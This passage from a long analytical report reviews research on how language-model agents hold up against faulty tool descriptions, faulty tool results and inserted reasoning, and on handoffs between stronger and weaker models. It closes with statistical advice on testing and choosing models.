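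The capability index is only weakly related to the share retained, and Xu and colleagues found no significant link on either benchmark. The three models with the highest index lost less than half as much as the others on average. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash differ by one point on the index, and on APEX-Agents one lost 4.4% and the other 46.6%.

### Uncertainty in relative degradation

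Each clean score comes from one run on 25 tasks. For a model that solves half the tasks on a pass/fail test, the margin of error is about 20 points in either direction. Comparing the same tasks with and without faults removes some of this uncertainty, but not the chance variation in the single clean run. The choice of tasks adds further uncertainty, because Xu and colleagues used only the 25 of Toolathlon's 79 tasks for which they could finish all the runs within their computing budget, which may have favoured shorter tasks. They also do not explain GPT-5.6 Sol's clean score of 34.0, which is not possible if each of the 25 tasks was run once and scored pass/fail, since every score would then be a multiple of 4.

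Relative degradation is (C − P) / C, where C is the clean score and P is the perturbed score. Xu and colleagues divide by C so that a model with a low clean score does not look robust merely because its score has little room to fall. But comparing relative degradation with the clean score then uses C in both quantities, which can produce a correlation by itself.

Most of the 0.77 correlation between clean score and share of score retained on Toolathlon seems to arise because models lose similar numbers of points, which are a smaller share of a higher score. The points lost are almost unrelated to the clean score (correlation −0.15). If every model had lost 6.6 points, the actual average, GPT-5.6 Sol would have lost 19% of its score and Qwen3.8-Max 55%, and ranking the models by share retained would give the same order as ranking them by clean score.

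Luck in the clean run has the opposite effect. It lowers the correlation between clean score and share retained, because a lucky clean run makes a model look both more capable and more fragile. For example, Hunyuan-3-High's clean score on Toolathlon corresponds to 4 of 25 tasks, and its degradation was 48%. With one fewer success in the clean run, its degradation would have been about 31%, and with one more, about 58%. This effect may explain part of the −0.13 correlation on APEX-Agents.

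Rabanser and colleagues' robustness ratio, P / C, has the same weakness. They also cap it at 1, so a model that happens to do better under perturbation is scored as unaffected, while one that happens to do worse is scored as less robust.

### Faulty tool results

*AgentPerturb* alters the descriptions of tools but not the results they return, and other tests suggest that faulty results do more harm. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested seven models on tasks that need one tool call. The models succeeded in 92.7 to 100% of clean tasks and 66.4 to 76.6% of perturbed ones. Average success was 91.8% with altered tool descriptions and 45.5% with faulty tool output. The three models with perfect scores on clean tasks scored 70.6 to 76.6% on perturbed ones.

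Some of those failures were probably unavoidable. When the tool's output lacked necessary evidence, the models succeeded in 14.2% of cases. A human annotator judged the answer at least partly recoverable in all the mildest cases sampled, but only 35% of the most severe ones. The test therefore overstates how fragile the models are, though missing evidence does not explain the failures on mild cases.

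*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison, with 25 model configurations and four runs per task. It disturbs either the simulated user's messages or the tool results on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Configurations with higher clean scores tended to keep a larger share of their score when tool results were faulty (rank correlation 0.51, calculated from the published table), but this relationship was weaker when user messages were faulty (0.19). With 25 independent models, a correlation must be about 0.40 to be distinguishable from chance, but these configurations are not all independent, because several are the same model with reasoning switched on and off. As on Toolathlon, the number of points lost to faulty tool results is only weakly related to the clean score (0.20).

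Wang and colleagues' table does not fully support their conclusion that reasoning ability and robustness are "not closely related". They drew this conclusion because reasoning models often treated noise as meaningful and built an argument around it. With faulty tool results on τ²-bench, the reasoning configurations kept 69% of their clean score on average and the others kept 62%. On the search tasks, the reasoning configurations kept 78% and the others 82%.

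Wang and colleagues also found that noise harmed most models' performance more in the middle of a task than at the beginning or end. They suggest that this may be because an agent halfway through a task has begun to rely on what it has read and is less likely to check new information. In Li and Goyal's test, by contrast, distractions in a single reasoning trace did the most harm at the start.

### Undetected faults and their cost

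Xu and colleagues read all 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved a clean task but failed a perturbed version. In 27 cases, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong. In two it briefly expressed doubt, and in one it stated a problem clearly but then gave up without asking the user. It never suspected a fault in its instructions, context or tools. The most common error, in 13 cases, was to accept a corrupted value and use it in later steps.

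In one case, an agent had to calculate the value that an acquisition adds to a company. The correct calculation subtracts the multiple paid for the target (4.5) from the buyer's trading multiple (17.1) and multiplies the difference by the target's earnings of $466 million, which gives $5,871.6 million. Xu and colleagues removed the figure 17.1 from the notes of the earlier conversation, but it still appeared twice in a slide deck that the agent could open. The agent searched the deck only for the earnings figure, multiplied it by 4.5 and reported $2,097 million.

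An agent can fail without giving any sign of trouble, and a supervisor who waits for such a sign would miss most of the errors in these 30 cases. Because all 30 are failures by one model, they cannot show whether agents that express doubt recover more often.

Successful runs can also use more tokens. With faulty inputs, Hunyuan-3-High used 73% more tokens per successful run on average, and its successes per million tokens fell by 44%. The median token use hardly changed, because a few runs in which the agent got stuck in loops account for most of the increase.

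False tool descriptions seemed particularly harmful to the same model, lowering its success rate by 21 points, compared with about 5 points when a tool was missing or a fake one was added. A missing tool produces an error message, while a tool with a false description still runs. But each group contained only about 20 cases, so the difference is four lost tasks versus one.

### A stronger model continuing a weaker model's work

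In a handoff, the second model receives the files that the first model changed and often a record of the first model's reasoning, commands and test results. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2026) studied handoffs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automatic tests. It paired Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Claude Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. The handoff came at one of seven points, from the 5th to the 50th percentile of the number of steps the first model takes on tasks of similar difficulty.

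The second model always kept the changed files. It also received the full record, a summary written by one of the two models, or nothing else. The table shows the average results over the seven points when the weaker model started and the stronger one took over.

| Method | Claude: solved (%) | Claude: cost per task ($) | GPT: solved (%) | GPT: cost per task ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model alone | 60.7 | 0.40 | 58.7 | 0.06 |
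| Stronger model alone | 79.2 | 0.72 | 83.7 | 0.47 |
| Handoff with full record | 69.2 | 1.61 | 67.5 | 0.36 |
| Handoff with first model's summary | 71.8 | 0.75 | 68.8 | 0.27 |
| Handoff with second model's summary | 69.6 | 0.98 | 68.8 | 0.43 |
| Handoff with files only | 72.4 | 0.81 | 79.7 | 0.50 |

With the full record, the handoff recovered less than half of the stronger model's advantage. For Claude, it also cost more than twice as much as using Opus from the start. Discarding Haiku's work and restarting with Opus would have solved more problems for $0.90 per task, including the cost of Haiku's work. The full record is expensive because the model reprocesses it at every step. Each Opus step cost 2.2 times as much with the record as with Haiku's summary.

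Removing the record raised the share of problems solved by 3.1 percentage points for Claude (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 5.0) and 12.2 points for GPT (9.2 to 15.4). Even then, the share was 4 to 7 points lower than when the stronger models worked alone, so the weaker model's files also lowered it.

A weaker model's record therefore acts somewhat like a distraction, even though it concerns the right task. Telling Opus that another model had done the earlier work raised its success rate only slightly, from 69.3% to 70.5%.

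The result does not hold for every kind of task. Ganz and colleagues also tested 535 conversations in which users revealed their requirements one at a time. Switching from Haiku to Opus in these conversations recovered 86% of Opus's advantage, presumably because the important work came after the last requirement. On 200 web-search questions, Sol recovered 95.8% of its advantage when it continued Luna's searches, though this cost more than using Sol from the start.

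### A weaker model continuing a stronger model's work

The reverse handoff is closer to the guidance tests, in which a model received the beginning of a stronger model's trace. The weaker model's success rates in this table differ slightly from those above because each comparison covers only tasks the first model had not finished before the handoff.

| Method | Claude: solved (%) | Claude: cost per task ($) | GPT: solved (%) | GPT: cost per task ($) |
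|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model alone | 54.6 | 0.41 | 63.6 | 0.05 |
| Stronger model alone | 75.8 | 0.85 | 85.8 | 0.47 |
| Handoff with full record | 65.6 | 0.51 | 81.0 | 0.41 |
| Handoff with first model's summary | 66.8 | 0.52 | 79.8 | 0.43 |
| Handoff with second model's summary | 63.7 | 0.53 | 80.4 | 0.42 |
| Handoff with files only | 60.9 | 0.59 | 75.4 | 0.43 |

Haiku's solve rate was 11 percentage points higher when it continued from Opus's work and full record than when it worked alone, and each task cost only 10 cents more. Luna gained 17 points when it took over from Sol, but this cost almost as much as using Sol throughout, because Sol usually needs only about 18 steps and had already taken many of them before the handoff.

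This time the record helped. Without it, Haiku's solve rate was 4.7 points lower and Luna's was 5.6 points lower. Both models also took more steps, probably to work out what the first model had been doing. Each still got more than half of its gain from the files alone, 6.3 of 11 points for Haiku and 11.8 of 17.4 for Luna.

In the Claude pair, Haiku with the full record recovered 35% of Opus's advantage after early handoffs and 61% after later ones. Luna recovered about the same share of Sol's advantage in both cases, 81% after early handoffs and 77% after later ones.

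The files one model hands to another can already contain the solution, just as a partial trace can contain the answer to a mathematics problem. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, checked for this by running the official tests on the files before each handoff. In 61 of 181 handoffs, the files already solved the problem, so the second model only had to avoid breaking them. Neither of the other handoff studies reports this check, so some of what appears to be guidance in those studies may be finished work.

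In 110 of KC and Budathoki's 181 handoffs, the second model received a problem that was still unsolved. Their three models, all of similar size, solved 14 to 24% of these problems when given only the files and 24 to 28% when also given the most useful form of record. Across all 181 handoffs, a record reduced the median number of actions and tool responses by 20 to 59%. The record mainly saved the second model from repeating work and did less to help it solve additional problems.

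### When a cheaper model can take over

In *AgentBaton*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied when a stronger model has done enough of a task for a cheaper one to take over. The cheaper model was Qwen 3.8 27B, which runs on local hardware, and the main test was DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks. Qwen alone solved 29.2% of them. When Kimi K3 handed over to Qwen at 45% of its usual progress, the two models solved 72.6%, almost the same as Kimi K3's 73.5% alone, at a 61.5% lower cost.

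The reverse order worked much worse. When Qwen did the first 30% and Kimi K3 continued with the full record in its context, the success rate was 47.8%. The rate rose to 62.0% when Kimi K3 could instead consult the record in a separate file, but this was still well below its success rate alone. This agrees with the results of Ganz and colleagues on different tasks and models.

To find out what made handoffs succeed, Li and colleagues examined cases in which Qwen failed after one handoff point but succeeded after the next. They found three common signs of readiness:

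- a substantial piece of work exists, such as a program that runs
- running, testing or inspecting it has produced real feedback
- the remaining work is narrow, such as a specific repair or a final check

A stronger model's unfinished work can help Qwen even when it contains errors. In one task, the agent had to write a file-compression program. When Qwen took over after 30% of the stronger model's work, the program produced files that crashed the decompressor, and Qwen could not finish the task. At 45%, the program was still wrong, but the stronger model had traced the fault to how the program encoded the first token. Qwen then rewrote the encoder and solved the task.

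Asking the stronger model to hand over at the right time was unreliable. Kimi K3 never handed over, GLM-5.3 did in 6 of 113 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol did in all of them. Li and colleagues therefore trained a small model, AgentBaton, to read the record after each step and decide whether to hand over. They tested it with 11 pairs of models on DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. AgentBaton reduced the average cost by 65.9%. In 12 of the 22 combinations of pair and benchmark, accuracy improved or fell by less than 5% of the stronger model's score, and in the other 10 it fell by more.

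Some users would save less than the paper reports, because Li and colleagues count Qwen as free and ignore the cost of hardware and electricity. Small differences in accuracy mean little, since the paper gives GLM-5.3's success rate on DeepSWE at maximum effort as 61.1% in one table and 69.0% in another without explaining the discrepancy. Handing over at a fixed percentage of the stronger model's progress gave similar accuracy to AgentBaton, although in practice nobody knows in advance how long a task will take.

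### Guidance beyond a single trace

These results are some evidence that guidance can take a model beyond its own ability. Qwen's success rate rose from 29.2% to 72.6% on the same 113 tasks, so it completed at least 49 tasks that it had failed alone. The researchers did not use Qwen's failures to select the tasks, so luck on a second attempt probably explains little of such a large gain. But Qwen received working files and test results as well as reasoning, and some of those files may have needed little more work. The gain therefore shows that a weaker model can finish a stronger model's work, but not necessarily that it can follow the stronger model's reasoning.

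Scores on whole tasks also didn't predict very well how a model would do after taking over another model's work. Li and colleagues tested two cheaper models, Qwen 3.8 27B and GPT-5.6 Luna, on work started by the same five stronger models. The averages below come from their published results with AgentBaton.

| Benchmark | Qwen alone | Luna alone | Qwen after handoff | Luna after handoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
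| DeepSWE | 29.2 | 60.2 | 63.0 | 72.1 |
| Terminal-Bench | 69.7 | 82.2 | 84.7 | 82.9 |

When the two models finished work that a stronger model had started, Luna's lead of 31 points on DeepSWE shrank to 9, and its lead of 12.5 points on Terminal-Bench disappeared. The stronger model had presumably already done most of the steps on which the two differ, leaving steps that either could do. Two receiving models are too few to establish a general rule, but a buyer who needs a model only to finish such work could easily overpay by choosing the one with the higher score on whole tasks.

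## Choosing a model when disturbance or guidance is expected

To choose a model, a buyer can list the disturbances that the intended use will produce, decide whether benchmark scores predict well enough how models handle them, and run a direct test if they don't. Many uses don't justify a direct test. But when outside text enters a model's reasoning, even rare disturbances can matter more than a lead of several points on a benchmark.

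### Listing the likely disturbances

For an agent, the 12 kinds of fault in *AgentPerturb* make a useful checklist. The buyer can ask what could be missing, irrelevant or wrong in each of the four sources of information it covers. The checklist leaves out faulty tool results and another model's unfinished work, so the buyer has to add them. For a model that only answers questions, the list may be limited to typos, odd formatting and rewording.

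Xu and colleagues found that faults in the same source tended to harm the same tasks more than faults of the same type in different sources did. So a buyer who cannot test all 12 kinds of fault should probably test one or two types in every source rather than every type in one source.

The list should also separate faults that produce an error message from those that don't. A tool that times out is easier to notice than one that returns last month's prices. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), a study of agents with faulty tools, groups its results this way and cites earlier findings that silent errors are harder to catch.

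Silent faults don't appear in error logs, so the buyer has to estimate their frequency by reading a sample of past runs. If 8% of runs contain a disturbance, a random sample of 500 runs will usually give an estimate accurate to within about 2.4 percentage points.

Small risks at each step add up over a long task, as an agent's own errors do. If each step has an independent 1% chance of a disturbance, about 18% of 20-step runs will contain at least one.

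### When the benchmark score is enough

The table gives a rough guide to which uses need a direct test.

| Expected in use | Value of the benchmark score | Direct test |
|---|---|---|
| Mild rewording of a task the model has mastered | Usually enough | Only for close candidates or costly errors |
| Typos or unusual formatting | Rough guide | Short test with the expected changes |
| Outside text in the reasoning trace | Very little | Needed |
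| Faulty instructions, files or tools | Fair guide to the order of models, poor guide to their losses | Needed, in the real environment |
| Finishing a stronger model's work | Rough guide that can exaggerate differences | Needed, with the actual pair of models |
| Taking over a weaker model's work | Poor guide | Needed, with and without the earlier record |

For agents, Xu and colleagues also advise measuring robustness directly in the target environment. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026), which tested eight models as scientific agents, supports this advice. Agents with higher accuracy on clean tasks were not necessarily more robust, and some lost much more than weaker agents.

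Researchers disagree about how useful separate robustness tests are. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that such tests may deserve less emphasis, because robustness improves as models master a task. Li and Goyal conclude that robustness to outside reasoning "does not emerge as a byproduct of benchmark optimization". They propose their tests as an extra criterion for developers choosing a teacher for distillation or a checkpoint to release.

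Both findings can be right because Ashury-Tahan and colleagues studied mild changes to the prompt, while Li and Goyal studied passages inserted into the reasoning from elsewhere.

The advice to worry less about robustness suits simple, well-practised tasks such as sorting film reviews. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues point out that models may be ready for older tasks that researchers have abandoned as too easy. Many commercial tasks are closer to these older tasks than to the hardest current benchmarks.

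The same advice works less well for choosing between models with similar scores. On MMLU, GPT-OSS-120B was only 6 points more accurate than GPT-OSS-20B, but their consistency differed by 40%. The advice is also risky where a changed answer has serious consequences, because no model was fully consistent even on film reviews.

Li and Goyal's advice suits developers whose models will share a reasoning trace with other models or with tools. In their training runs, benchmark scores alone would not have revealed the weakness that student models picked up from one teacher model. Their test needs about 1,000 continuations per model, which takes little compute compared with training. But the evidence comes from small student models. Developers whose models will only answer clean prompts have little reason to follow the advice.

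### A worked example

Suppose a share p of runs is disturbed. A simple estimate of the model's score in use is:

expected score = benchmark score × (1 − p + p × recoverability)

For example, a model with a benchmark score of 80% and a recoverability of 50% would score 72% if a fifth of its runs were disturbed. The next table applies the formula to AM-Thinking-32B and Qwen3-8B, using their mathematics scores and their recoverability on the shared set (33.4% and 85.9%).

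| Share of runs disturbed | AM-Thinking-32B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82.6 | 79.1 |
| 5% | 79.8 | 78.5 |
| 8% | 78.2 | 78.2 |
| 20% | 71.6 | 76.9 |
| 50% | 55.1 | 73.5 |

AM-Thinking-32B scores 3.5 points higher than Qwen3-8B when no runs are disturbed. Each additional percentage point of disturbed runs lowers its expected score by about 0.55 points, compared with 0.11 for Qwen3-8B. Their expected scores are equal when about 8% of runs are disturbed (3.5 / (55.0 − 11.2)), and above that Qwen3-8B is the better choice.

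The estimate rests on four assumptions:

- each disturbed run contains one distraction like those in the test
- disturbances affect easy and hard problems equally often
- the model recovers equally often on all the problems it can solve
- a disturbance never helps the model solve a problem it would otherwise fail

The third assumption is the most doubtful, because the shared set contains only easy problems. The individual sets contain harder ones, but they understate recovery for this purpose. Li and Goyal oversampled problems that the model rarely solves, and the benchmark score already includes the model's ordinary failures on such problems, so the formula would count those failures twice.

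The break-even point does not change much with the choice of recovery figures. All figures below are percentages, and the last column is calculated from the published results.

| Recovery figures used | AM-Thinking-32B | Qwen3-8B | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared set, all insertion points | 33.4 | 85.9 | 8.0 |
| Shared set, start of the trace | 16.5 | 71.0 | 7.6 |
| Shared set, 80% of the way through | 44.0 | 89.5 | 9.2 |
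| Shared set, original first paragraph kept | 57.1 | 93.4 | 11.6 |
| Individual sets | 25.3 | 68.8 | 9.5 |
| Individual sets, problems always solved unaided | 28.9 | 77.9 | 8.5 |
| Individual sets, distractions twice as long | 28.0 | 66.2 | 10.7 |

Noise in the benchmark scores matters more. If each AIME average varies by about 2.5 points between repeated measurements, the 3.5-point lead has a margin of error of about 2 points, which puts the break-even between 3% and 13%. The first assumption adds further uncertainty, because marked tool output may be easier to dismiss than pre-filled text, so the break-even for tool use could be higher.

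A buyer should also consider models other than these two, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B. On the shared-set figures, it overtakes AM-Thinking-32B at a disturbance rate of only 3.3% and stays ahead of Qwen3-8B at every disturbance rate. On the individual-set figures, Qwen3-8B overtakes Qwen3-30B-A3B at about 26%.

A buyer who can run clean and disturbed versions of the intended tasks can calculate the expected score without a recoverability figure. It is (1 − p) × C + p × P, where p is the share of runs that are disturbed and C and P are the clean and disturbed scores. This removes the last two assumptions. In *AgentPerturb*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 88.0 on clean APEX-Agents tasks and 47.0 on disturbed ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.5 and 80.6. By this formula, GPT-5.6 Sol is the better choice once about 7% of runs are disturbed. With only 25 tasks, though, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 2.5-point lead on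 clean tasks could easily be due to chance.

### Problems, insertion points and controls

A direct test should start with several clean attempts at each of the buyer's own tasks. A shared set of tasks allows a fair comparison between models, while a separate set for each model shows how it performs near the limit of its ability. One weak candidate makes the shared set very easy, so it makes sense to drop unsuitable models before building it.

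A test should disturb the model's reasoning at the points where disturbances are expected in use. Li and Goyal averaged results over five insertion points, which is reasonable when the location is unknown but can hide how a model does at the location that matters. For example, R1-Qwen-32B recovered less often than R1-Qwen-7B on average, but more often from distractions late in the reasoning trace.

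The length and number of disturbances in a test should also be realistic. Romanou and colleagues found that accuracy fell steadily as they added more typos to a prompt. When they tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU with pairs of perturbations, some pairs lowered accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than either perturbation alone, and the order of the two affected the result. Testing each fault separately, as Xu and colleagues did, could therefore underestimate the harm when faults occur together.

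Every disturbed run needs an undisturbed control. In a trace test, the control should have the model continue from the same cut trace with nothing inserted. If the model solves 80 of 100 problems in the control and 60 with a distraction inserted, the distraction lowered its score by 20 points, not 40.

An agent's final answer may not be enough to judge whether it succeeded. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* compares the state of the environment after each faulty run with the state the same model reaches in an independent clean run. It also records whether the agent treated the result as a problem, changed its next action, or called the same tool three or more times in a row. These records help distinguish an agent that noticed a fault from one that succeeded by luck.

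### Extra checks for guidance and cost

A guidance test also needs a fresh unaided run, to show how many of the previously failed problems the model would now solve by luck. It needs answer-forcing as well, to show how many the model can solve from the guide's text without further reasoning. The equivalent check for handoffs between agents is to test the first model's files before the second model starts.

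These checks can change which model looks best. In Li and Goyal's coding test, Qwen3-1.7B had the highest average guidability on the individual sets, at 56.4%, but it reached 46.7% when forced to answer at once, so its own reasoning added 9.7 points. OpenThinker3-1.5B came fourth with 49.4%, but its own reasoning added 14.3 points, the most of the seven models. A buyer who only wants finished programs should prefer the higher total. The gain from the model's own reasoning matters more if the guide will stop well before working out the solution.

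Searching the guide's text for the right answer takes less compute than answer-forcing, but it works well only for short answers such as numbers, not for programs.

The most useful measure of cost is the total number of tokens used in all runs, including failed ones, divided by the number of successes. For Hunyuan-3-High in *AgentPerturb*, faulty inputs raised this figure by about 79%. A buyer who looked only at the median cost of a successful run would have missed this increase.

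### Sample size

The usual 95% margin of error for a success rate q measured on n problems is 1.96 × √(q(1 − q) / n). The table gives it in percentage points.

| Number of problems | Success rate of 50% | Success rate of 75% | Success rate of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 19.6 | 17.0 | 11.8 |
| 100 | 9.8 | 8.5 | 5.9 |
| 200 | 6.9 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 1.9 |

With 200 problems and a success rate of 75%, the 95% margin of error is about plus or minus 6 points. With 25 tasks and a rate of 80%, it is about 16 points, or somewhat less if the test gives partial credit. Repeated runs on the same problems reduce the margin less than new problems do. Testing 200 problems at five insertion points gives 1,000 runs, but the margin at 75% is between 2.7 and 6 points, depending on how similar the five results for each problem are.

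Comparing two models takes more data than measuring one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 80% and 70%, a buyer needs about 290 problems per model. For rates of 80% and 75%, the buyer needs about 1,090 per model. Giving both models the same problems usually reduces these numbers.

Some differences in recovery are large enough to detect with a small pilot. If one model recovers in 86% of cases and another in 33%, testing each on 20 problems will almost always show which is better. It makes sense to start with a pilot of this size, drop any model that does very badly, and run the larger test only on close candidates.

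### Standard definitions of perturbations

Robustness studies can use the same name, such as "typos", for different edits, because each research team usually writes its own software (Tran, 2026, *perturber*). A buyer who compares a supplier's published robustness score with an in-house result could therefore mistake a difference between the tests for a difference between the models.

IBM Research's open-source *perturber* software is meant to solve this problem. Its catalogue defines 68 perturbations in 11 families, including word changes, formatting, padding and paraphrases. Three entries cover typing errors: simple character-level errors, simulated human errors (such as keyboard slips and common misspellings), and errors written by a language model. Testers can report the exact entry, its settings and the random seed so that anyone else can produce the same altered text. This doesn't work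 for perturbations that call a language model, such as paraphrases, because their output can vary.

Tran also shows that average accuracy can hide changes in individual answers. Swapping easily confused words, such as "their" and "there", left the accuracy of every model tested almost unchanged, yet about 50 answers changed for each model, with roughly as many going from right to wrong as from wrong to right. A buyer who needs consistent answers should count both kinds of change, then subtract the number that occur when the unaltered test is repeated.

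A standard definition does not guarantee that a change preserves meaning. Tran used a language model to check this on only six input texts. The model rated formatting and padding changes as preserving meaning every time, but word-level changes only 74% of the time, so buyers should check a sample of altered prompts from their own tasks. The catalogue covers only the text and format of the input, so there is still no comparable standard for inserted reasoning, faulty tool results or handoffs.

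### Limited access to the reasoning

Many commercial services don't let customers write into a model's reasoning, so buyers can't run Li and Goyal's test on those models. According to Anthropic's *migration guide* for Claude Fable 5.1, the service returns an error if a customer tries to pre-fill the model's reply. OpenAI describes its models' reasoning tokens as internal. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* is an exception, with an experimental option for supplying the start of the model's reasoning. Buyers can also run the test on any open-weight model they host themselves.

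Agent tests face restrictions as well. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a notice to developers, explains that the service returns the model's reasoning in encrypted blocks, which customers send back with the next request. For Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, the service rejects the request if the customer has changed the earlier messages, tools or system prompt, unless the customer chooses to have the affected reasoning removed instead. Anthropic introduced the rule to stop others from extracting the reasoning to train their own models. Robustness tests should therefore include faults from the start or introduce them in new messages and tool results, because editing the history partway through would either cause a rejection or also remove some of the model's earlier reasoning.

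For most buyers of closed models, restrictions on access to the reasoning matter less for testing disturbance than for guidance. If customers can't pre-fill the reasoning, outside text will reach the model mainly through messages and tool results, and a test can disturb both. For guidance, the restrictions limit what one model can pass to another. Claude Fable 5.1 can read the reasoning of Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, but neither of them can read its reasoning. A handoff from the newer model to one of the older ones therefore has to rely on files, summaries and the visible record, and the buyer should test it that way.
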